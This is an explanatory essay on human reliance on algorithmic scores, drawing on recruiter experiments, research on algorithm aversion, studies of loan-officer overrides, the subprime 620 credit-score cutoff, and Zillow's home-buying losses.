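A candidate is good with probability *p*. A computer gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Among good candidates, the scores have density *a*·*s*^(*a*−1), and among bad ones *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). The number *a* measures how precise the computer is. At *a* = 1 the score is useless, and as *a* rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is:

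P(good | *s*) = *p*·*s*^(*a*−1) / [*p*·*s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter gets 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. They can follow the score for free, or investigate, which costs *C* and always reveals the truth. Investigating is therefore worth 1 − *C*, and following the score is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter investigates only when P(good | *s*) lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

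A more precise computer produces fewer of these uncertain cases. Each recommendation is more likely to be right, but the recruiter also investigates fewer of them, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose half of the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1. The formulas then give:

| Computer's accuracy alone | Cases the recruiter investigates | Accuracy of the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
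| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |

Raising the computer's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% makes the final decisions slightly worse. But the recruiter investigates half as much, so their payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.91 to 0.94. An employer that pays for each investigation would gain in the same way. The employer loses only if it pays the recruiter the same amount regardless of how much they investigate and has no other use for the time saved.

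The result also depends on the assumption that investigation always reveals the truth, which is why a useless computer leads to perfect decisions in the first row. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic but argues that the tension would remain under a weaker assumption.

### The experiment with recruiters

To test the theory, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

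Each recruiter randomly received a nearly perfect model, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no model. The recruiters knew how accurate their model was. They practised on 12 applications, eight of them with the model, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

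| Model | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 19 seconds |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% model spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% model, and were less likely to follow its advice. However, recruiters with the 85% model spent about as long as those with no model at all, so the weaker model seems to have made people more careful, rather than the better model making them less careful.

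The evidence that the weaker model led to better decisions is thin. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Dell'Acqua also scored recruiters on a ten-point scale that accounted for their confidence, and the weaker model's advantage on that scale was borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

Recruiters with the 85% model would have done much better if they had always followed it. They got about 26 of every 100 decisions wrong, while the model got only 15 wrong, so at least 11 of their errors must have come from rejecting good advice. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect model lost much of its advantage, and the more experienced recruiters lost more. Inattention may have contributed to the errors, but under-reliance caused many of them.

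### Would this happen in lending or fraud review?

Dell'Acqua's theory applies best where a person must sign off on every case. A bank that sends an analyst only its yellow cases has already picked out the uncertain ones, which are worth checking even under the theory. The same is true of a merchant whose staff review only payments with middling fraud scores.

Checks are also much less reliable in lending than in the theory, so a lender loses less when analysts stop checking. Take the earlier example of 1,000 recommended loans with a 5% default rate, where analysts caught 40% of the bad loans and the lender made $260,750. Suppose the lender buys a better model and the analysts stop paying attention, but it still spends $20,000 on their time. Its profit would be the same if the new model cut the default rate to about 3.4%. It would earn more than before if the rate fell further, and less if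 the rate fell only to 4%.

The recruiters had another advantage over loan analysts because they knew how accurate their model was and had tested it. An analyst may wait months to see a default. If the model gets worse in the meantime, for example because the economy changes, the analyst may keep trusting it as much as its earlier performance justified. Dell'Acqua's suggestion that employers might sometimes prefer a less accurate model would not solve this problem. A lender that followed it would lose accuracy for certain, and its analysts might not become more attentive.

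### Why people reject models that beat them

People rejected much of the nearly perfect model's advice, so they do not simply defer to computers. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people's willingness to use a model can fall sharply once they have seen it make mistakes. In their main experiments, participants chose which forecasts to bet on. Before choosing, some saw the results of practice forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, while others saw no results.

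The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither set of forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

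Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred advice from algorithms. The results differ mostly because the two teams gave people different tasks.

Logg and colleagues' participants were willing to use an algorithm they had not seen make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent before they had seen its results, so the two papers' findings are consistent for people who are new to a model.

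People also favour their own judgement over other people's. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's record. They found that 88% of people chose the model over another participant's estimate, but 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence, and would show up with a human adviser too.

Expertise has a similar effect. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on tasks that included geopolitical forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. As a result, they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. People are also more inclined to rely on their own judgment when a task seems easy, as the lenient bonus rule showed.

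These experiments used simple statistical models or just labels, years before most people had used a chatbot. Newer evidence suggests that seeing a model err does not always deter people from relying on it. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. The results probably differ because Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true answers, whereas Beck and colleagues' participants had to notice the errors themselves.

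Lenders can see whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. If people lose trust in a model only when they see its mistakes, analysts could come to distrust its approvals but keep trusting its rejections, no matter how many of those are wrong.

### What the reviews add

Romeo and Conti's review adds that people sometimes follow advice because it matches what they already believe, which is easy to confuse with deference. Three of its 35 studies found no automation bias and pointed to this cause instead. In one, participants used a score to help decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a Dutch teacher had a similar score. A prejudiced loan analyst could follow a model's unfair rejections in the same way, and making that analyst more confident in their own judgement would not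 help. Only three of the review's studies were about finance, so it is uncertain how common this is among lenders.

People can detect some of a model's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on predictions more when the predictions were right than when they were wrong. This alone does not show whether people can tell the difference well enough to improve on the model.

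In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could combine different kinds of tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In tasks where people chose between set options, as in most credit and fraud decisions, this shortfall was 0.27.

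Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and a model was 73% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and the model was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

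On hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% for the model alone to 69% for people using it. That drop can only have come from people overriding the model when it was right, because over-reliance on yes-or-no questions cannot by itself reduce accuracy below the model's. The overall shortfall is therefore not a measure of over-reliance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but did worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Newer AI has therefore not removed the problem, at least in the experiments published so far.

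Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when it came with an explanation. The 2026 analysis also found that people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tested. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments could explain them. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide to conventional credit and fraud scores.

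Dividing the work between analyst and model would be a real change for many lenders. The analyst often judges an application the model has already judged, but could instead check something the model has not, such as whether the applicant's employer exists.

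## Loan officers and credit models

A loan officer can ask an applicant why last year's sales fell, or whether a brother would help with the repayments. The answers are soft information, facts about a borrower that are hard to put in a database, and they are the best argument for letting a person overrule a credit model. Officers can also overrule a model for bad reasons, such as a tie to the borrower or pressure to meet a target for new loans. Several research teams have measured the financial results of these overrides at working lenders.

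Models usually make better use than loan officers of information already in the database. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a machine learning model used such data much better than loan officers did. The officers used only a few of the figures that were useful to the model, and concentrated on striking ones such as large jumps in cash flow. But they also used those figures as red flags to decide where to ask for more soft information. It makes sense for the model to analyse the data and for officers to follow up with the owner, which the model can't do.

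Soft information is easy to misread. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found that using it led to worse loans at a large federal credit union when officers were busy. A hurried conversation with an applicant may therefore lead to a worse lending decision than no conversation.

### A slider for trade credit

Suppliers often deliver goods and let the customer pay later, which makes them lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a randomized experiment with 428 suppliers that used a credit-scoring platform called Credit2B. For each customer, the platform's neural network produced a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of paying on time, and a recommended credit line. The suppliers had 7,000 customers each on average, so they could not investigate every one.

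Many of the suppliers had internal rules that made it hard to depart from the recommendation. Staff had to file the platform's report to get a loan approved, and some needed a senior manager's permission to lend a different amount. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider that moved the recommended credit line up or down, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so staff could depart from the model's original recommendation and still satisfy the paperwork.

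Before the experiment, the amounts suppliers lent differed from the recommended lines by about 51% on average in both groups. This gap then grew by 18 percentage points more in the group with the slider, as suppliers used it. These suppliers did not lend more in total, but they made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

Late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

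The whole improvement came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the others with listed companies or with private companies that were on social media. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now use public information well beyond financial statements, which leaves people an advantage only with the most obscure borrowers. That advantage might consist of knowing the kind of detail found in the suppliers' files. For example, one customer had assured a supplier that it would eventually pay, because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

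The slider made credit results worse for customers that had many suppliers competing for them. Late payments rose relative to the control group, and the average Experian score fell by 1.2 points. However, total orders grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider than for the control group. These suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, although the order data are totals for each supplier and don't show which customers placed the extra orders. If so, judging the suppliers' decisions only by late payments would mistake a reasonable business decision for a bad override.

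The experiment assigned the slider at random, so it is strong evidence that discretion helped. But the researchers tracked payments for only two months and did not register in advance which types of customer they would compare. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not with the model alone.

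### Overriding a model that contradicts itself

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) used a field experiment at a microlender, a company that makes very small loans, to study which of an algorithm's recommendations staff should reject. Evaluators assessed applications together with the algorithm. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

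Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. This is unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI typically do worse than the better of the two would alone. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed with it too much made the decisions worse.

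Frequent overriding can lower accuracy even when it catches most of the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose an algorithm is right about 90 of 100 applications, and an evaluator overrides 30 of its recommendations, including nine of the ten mistakes. The other 21 overrides replace correct recommendations with wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 78.

Evaluators chose better when the algorithm's reasons conflicted with its recommendation. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a fully repaid earlier loan among its main reasons. Evaluators who noticed such a conflict were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and their disagreement was more likely to be correct. Evaluators also disagreed because they made decisions differently from the algorithm, but this did not improve results. A loan officer therefore has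 a stronger case for an override when the model's reasons don't fit its recommendation than when the officer would just have given income more weight.

According to Lu, seeing the reasons did not make evaluators override much more often, but it made their overrides more selective, reducing wrong rejections without significantly increasing wrong approvals. But in another microloan experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), evaluators added no value when they had only the machine's explanations or only a large volume of information.

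Looking for contradictions will also miss some errors. If an applicant forges a payslip, the model's reasons may be consistent with a wrong approval.

### A lender that brought its officers back

In 2021 a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, handed all its lending decisions to a model. It brought loan officers back in mid-2023. Regulators had capped the interest rate it could charge at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risk with higher rates. The company also wanted to reach a broader set of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

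*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a lending company approved in 2024. A model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns the application at random to an officer, who usually spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the salesperson handling the application. The officer then makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

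These officers did not defer much to the model, which had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved. On average, they lent about 162,000 yuan instead of the recommended 127,000, charged 14.5% annual interest instead of 18.2%, and set a term of 25 months instead of 17.

The officers still appeared to make money for the company. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. Measured loan by loan, the officers added an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, but their effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 percentage points. They reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans. Even with the extremes trimmed, their effect ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount lent to a gain of 11.4%.

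### How much did the officers really add?

Nobody knows what the company would have earned by following the model, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate it. In one example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much if the credit line had been half as large. Lending 50,000 yuan at the model's rate would have earned the company 3,491 yuan, so they attribute the other 2,442 yuan to the officer.

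But the model's credit line would have covered everything this borrower drew. If the borrower had taken the same 100,000 yuan at the model's higher rate, the profit would have been twice 3,491, or 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the company 1,049 yuan. Whether the decision made or lost money therefore depends on how the borrower would have responded to a smaller limit.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that the amount people draw rises almost in proportion to their credit limit. That is useful evidence, but officers may also give higher limits to people who plan to borrow more.

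The more troubling assumption in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* is that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms as on the officer's. Liu, in a discussion of the paper, objects that this hides the officers' worst mistakes. If an officer doubles the size of a loan and the borrower can't keep up with the payments, the calculation assigns the same default to the smaller loan that the model recommended, even though the borrower might have managed that one. Liu also points out that the assumption implies the model's recommendations contain no extra information about the risk of default, even though the company built the model to predict that risk.

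The problem is particularly awkward for loans the model would have rejected. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent this money to other people at the average interest rate. But they still base the repayments on the borrower the model would have rejected, so they underestimate the benefit of a correct rejection.

They repeated their analysis of what makes officers more or less valuable using only the 15,513 loans that did not default, and the results were similar. The company counts a loan as in default when a payment is at least ten days late. This check doesn't fully answer Liu, because it removes the loans on which an officer's generosity could have caused a default. A better point in their favour is that this company rarely loses the principal. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives or business associates,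 and ultimately sue.

The average gain of 0.21% is small enough that somewhat different assumptions could erase it. The safer conclusion is that officers made some loans much better and others much worse, not that they beat the model overall.

The data also cover only approved loans, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applications. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refused applicants whom the model approved. But the study can't measure how often officers over-relied on the model by accepting its wrong rejections.

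### What made the officers' decisions better or worse

Comparing different kinds of loans may be more informative than looking at the average. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify soft information, and other company records to identify conflicts of interest, distrust of the model and tiredness. The table converts their estimates into yuan for every 10,000 yuan lent. By comparison, the officers' average contribution was 21 yuan.

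| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution, compared with other loans |
|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support for the borrower | +46 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | +37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +22 |
| Comment discusses the prospects of the business | +22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −100 |
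| Officer was behind on loan approvals that day | −70 |
| Salesperson works in a remote area | −60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −147 |
| Officer requested documents the model had already processed | −48 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | −39 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | −23 |

The soft information is specific. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another found that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Both facts change how a lender should read the figures, and a model may not have access to them.

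Liu warns that these benefits may be overstated. Officers write their comments to justify an approval, and the data leave out applicants whom officers refused despite a family's promise of support. The positive figures may therefore partly reflect which loans officers chose to approve.

Loans did worse relative to the model's terms when the officer and borrower came from the same province, even though these officers might be expected to have better soft information. Chen and colleagues think the officers were too lenient. Officers also had a reason to approve loans quickly, because the company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Those who had fallen behind made less valuable decisions. Officers were also supposed to visit salespeople in remote areas to make sure they weren't misrepresenting applications, but the trips took a long time.

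The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. One officer told the researchers that officers with more than ten years of experience had better judgement than the model. The researchers did not measure this attitude for each loan, but treated loans to people with other debts as a sign of it. They reasoned that a model is better at such complicated cases, so a sensible officer would defer to it more. The large loss on these loans shows that officers handled them badly, but dislike of algorithms need not be the reason. Asking again for documents that the model has already processed is a more natural sign of distrust. It had a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for all the other circumstances.

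The effects of fatigue were also small, and busy hours and holidays are only rough signs of it. A tired officer might follow the model without thinking or make careless changes to its terms, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two. All the circumstances in the table, together with the month, the borrower's industry and the identity of the officer, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so a manager could not use them to predict which overrides will fail.

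Pay may matter more than any of these. Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and they may have focused on how many loans they approved. It then began weighing the number of loans and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months equally. The penalty for a shared home province shrank from 157 yuan per 10,000 to 31, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The benefit of information about family support rose from 20 yuan to 79.

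Other problems got worse. The penalty for being behind colleagues grew from 60 yuan to 94, and the penalty for borrowers with other debts grew from 132 to 172. The busiest hours made no difference in the first half of the year but cost 60 yuan in the second. Officers who had more reason to care about defaults may have put more effort into each case and trusted their own judgement more, even where the model's was better. However, the change applied to everyone at once, and the company separated its loan approval and sales departments at about the same time, so either change could have caused the shift.

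### Car loans without an underwriter

The officers in Zhejiang talked to each applicant. Models have a clearer advantage where people mostly assess the same data as the model. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned applications to a human underwriter or a fully automated system. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

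In the 2021 presentation of the study by Jansen and colleagues, the human underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4%. The machine's loans were 2.7 percentage points more profitable, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. The lender received about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans. Many of the loans had not reached the end of their term, so part of the profit is an estimate, but the machine's advantage was almost the same among the roughly 82,000 completed loans.

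The machine also set annual interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher than human underwriters did. The underwriters may have had a reason to keep rates low. According to Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, the lender paid them about $41 per contract on average, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. Because lenders bid against each other for each car loan, a lower rate makes it easier to win the contract and earn the per-contract payment.

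There is good evidence that this affected the human underwriters' decisions. The lender charged risky borrowers a higher interest rate if their loan was more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters made a suspiciously large number of loans just below this limit, where they could still offer a risky customer a competitive rate. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans in this range was eight percentage points lower than on the humans' loans. The machine's profit advantage in this range was 7.5 points, nearly three times its average advantage.

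Underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters fell behind on riskier loans and on those where default was harder to predict, even though human judgement seems most useful in these cases. Jansen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people's limited ability to process complicated information. Indarte asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the underwriters' incentives could also explain this result. The answer matters to lenders because they could change how they pay underwriters but could do little about the limits of human attention.

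The study compared people with full automation and had no group in which they worked together, so it doesn't show whether an underwriter would add anything to the machine's recommendation. It also reports how profitable the loans were, not the total profit, so the humans could have made up some of the difference in volume if their lower rates won more contracts. Indarte questions whether the result would carry over to small-business lending, where soft information matters more. Costello and colleagues' experiment suggests that it might not, since suppliers improved on the model where public data were scarcest. A car underwriter who receives an application through a dealer probably knows much less about the borrower than a supplier knows about a firm it has sold to for years.

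### Which overrides are worth making

An override has to be right often enough to pay for the times it is wrong, and how often that is depends on its direction. Take the earlier example of a lender that loses $6,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $500 when a borrower repays. If an officer approves 13 applicants whom the model rejected, 12 must repay for the lender to break even:

12 × $500 − 1 × $6,000 = $0

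If the officer instead refuses 13 applicants whom the model approved, the lender breaks even if just one of them would have defaulted, because the $6,000 loss avoided covers the $500 given up on each of the other 12. So at this lender an officer needs strong evidence to overturn a rejection, but only a reasonable suspicion to overturn an approval. Deferring to the model loses the most money when the officer has noticed something wrong with an applicant it approved.

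If the lender can recover most of its money after a default, overturning rejections is profitable even when fewer of these borrowers repay. If a default ultimately costs only $500, for example, just over half of them need to repay. The lender in Zhejiang is closer to this situation, which may help explain how its officers could approve so many applicants the model had rejected and still make a profit.

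Loan officers are most likely to improve on a credit model's recommendation when they have information the model lacks, or when the reasons given for the recommendation contradict it. A lender that tells its staff to follow the score in such cases will lose money on some loans and miss others that would have been profitable. Overrides are unlikely to help when officers reweigh data the model has already used, or when their pay depends on making the loan. A written reason for each override could help a manager tell these cases apart.

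The FDIC's two kinds of override, approving applicants who fell short of the criteria and declining applicants who met them, need separate standards because a default costs the lender more than a repaid loan earns. But the lower standard for declining people reflects only the lender's costs. At the break-even point, the officer turns away 12 people who would have repaid for each default prevented.

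## Lenders and companies that rely on one model

A loan officer can improve on a credit model by using soft information, but only if the lender still pays someone to collect it. The lender has little reason to do so once the score alone determines what it earns from a loan. Its loans may then perform worse than the score predicts, because the score's past accuracy depended partly on people checking what it left out. Economists have studied this in American subprime mortgages made before 2008, which went to borrowers who were riskier or had less proof of income than usual.

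### The jump at 620

Most subprime lenders sold their loans to investment banks, which pooled them and sold shares in the pool to investors, a practice known as securitization. The share of subprime lending that was securitized rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007). Investors could see the borrower's credit score, the interest rate and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), but not whether anyone had asked if the borrower's job was safe. A lender that spent money checking this got no higher price for the loan, and usually would not bear the loss if the borrower defaulted.

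In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, advised that borrowers with credit scores below 620 needed extra scrutiny. Keys and colleagues argue that subprime investors turned this advice into a rule of thumb, which made a loan to someone scoring 620 easier to sell than one to someone scoring 619. Because the two borrowers are almost equally risky, a large difference in how their loans perform probably means that the lender treated them differently.

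The researchers examined more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little or no proof of income, there were on average about 110% more just above 620 than just below it. The loans above the line should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often within two years. The difference was roughly half a percentage point to one point, or 10–25% of the average default rate of 5%. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios did not jump at 620, so different loan terms do not explain the higher default rate.

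Borrowers who fully documented their income and assets had a different cutoff, 600. Investors bought twice as many of these loans just above that cutoff as just below it, yet default rates were about the same on both sides. This fits the theory, because a lender with full records of a borrower's income has less to gain from asking further questions.

### Was the cutoff a mistake?

A lender that keeps all its loans and acts in its own best interest can also have more defaults just on the safer side of a cutoff. Suppose a default costs it $50,000, and a detailed check costs $500 and catches one in five of the borrowers who would default. The check breaks even at a 5% chance of default (0.2 × $50,000 × 5% = $500), so the lender should check only borrowers whose risk is above 5%. About 5% of the loans just below that risk level will then default, compared with about 4% of those just above it,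 because the check removes a fifth of the future defaulters.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, use a model of this kind to argue that the jump at 620 came from lenders' own underwriting rules. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers with scores above 660, a comprehensive review between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. It would still buy loans below 620 if the lender found good reasons to approve them. Fannie Mae set similar rules, and both companies built the cutoffs into software that recommended whether to approve a loan. When the software returned "approve", the lender usually approved the loan without further review. When it returned "refer", an employee might ask about savings or a recent drop in income, or interview the applicant.

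Bubb and Kaufman also had data on loans that lenders kept, which Keys and colleagues' main dataset lacked. They found jumps in lending and defaults at 620, but no jump in the share of loans that lenders sold. The cutoff still affected lending in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for these securities had shut down. Both findings are hard to explain if lenders relaxed their checks at 620 only because those loans were easier to sell.

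Keys and colleagues also tested their claim using laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey, which they believed made loans harder to securitize. The jumps at 620 shrank while the laws were in force. Bubb and Kaufman respond that the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly and did not change the share of loans sold. The two sides also disagree about whether loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac belong in the same analysis as loans bought by private investors. Bubb and Kaufman found that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, which makes it hard to treat the markets as separate.

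Bubb and Kaufman better explain the jump itself, but their argument does not show that securitization left lenders' screening unchanged overall. Three of the original researchers, Keys, Seru and Vig, returned to the question with data on both sold and retained loans. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), they report that securitization did affect how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

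Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at people who scored 620 or more. They disagree about whether this was a sensible way to save effort or a result of passing the risk to someone else. A high default rate just above a cutoff therefore does not by itself show over-reliance. Whether lenders relied too much on the score also depends on what further checks would have cost and how many defaults they would have prevented.

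### Why the default models failed

Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to estimate how many mortgages in a pool would default. These models relied on data from past loans, many of them made by lenders who had also used soft information.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same credit score. 900 have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, while 100 are about to lose their jobs and have a 40% chance. If loan officers ask about work and turn away the 100, then 4% of the loans default, and a model fitted to those loans will predict 4% for this score. If the lender then stops asking and lends to everyone, it can expect 36 defaults from the first group and 40 from the second, or 7.6% in total. The model still predicts 4%, missing almost half of the defaults, because it was fitted only to loans that the officers had screened.

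Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in subprime loans. They fitted a model to loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans on average, and used it to predict defaults on loans from later years, when the average was about 70%. The model used credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, interest rates and other recorded facts. It predicted that about 6.1% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did.

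The errors were largest among borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of their homes, for whom soft information should matter most. They were smaller for borrowers who had documented their income. A model fitted to the earliest loans predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000 with almost no average error, which suggests that the method worked until lending changed.

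Interest rates are another sign that lenders had stopped using soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in the rates borrowers paid in 1997, and almost 50% in 2006. Two borrowers with the same score and ratio had become much more likely to get the same rate, whatever a loan officer might have learned by talking to them.

The model predicted too few defaults even on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while house prices were rising, so falling prices don't fully explain its errors. Rajan and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They updated the model each year and included the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which lenders could not have known when they made it. About half of the error remained.

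The researchers did not know how many loans each lender sold, so they had to compare years. Other changes in the mortgage market could therefore account for some of the remaining error. In the published version of the study, Rajan and colleagues (2015) add that lenders had a reason to do more than neglect soft information, because they could profit from a loan that looked good on the facts reported to investors even when other facts suggested that the borrower was a poor risk.

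An investor who relied on the score could not have fixed this by reading each loan file more carefully, because the files never contained the missing information. Refitting the model to newer loans would have helped, but only after enough of them had defaulted, and lenders were making more loans in the meantime.

### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started Zillow Offers, which used models to buy homes directly from their owners, then repaired and resold them. Zillow already published the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's current value, for more than 100 million homes.

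Investors later sued the company. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarizes their account of how Zillow set its offers. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate. Other models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change by then. Zillow could therefore overpay for a home it had valued correctly on the day if its forecast of the market several months ahead was wrong.

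Zillow gradually reduced human review of its offers. BloombergQuint's *Zillow Home Flipping Experiment Doomed by Tech Algorithms* reports that a team in Seattle had vetted offers, but the company cut back these checks to save money and make offers faster. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, without involving a pricing expert. The losses from this change depend on how many bad offers the experts had been catching.

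In early 2021 the models made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and it bought fewer homes than it wanted. The investors allege that it responded with "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with its rival Opendoor. Managers added "overlays" that raised offers above the prices that both the algorithm and the company's analysts had suggested. The complaint puts the average increase over the summer at 4–8%, while a 2024 ruling, reproduced in Zillow Group's (2026) petition to the Supreme Court, describes increases of up to 7%. Zillow does not seem to dispute that it used the manual overlays, since it argued on appeal that it had not revealed them until November 2021.

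Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. In November Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240–265 million of losses in the next quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

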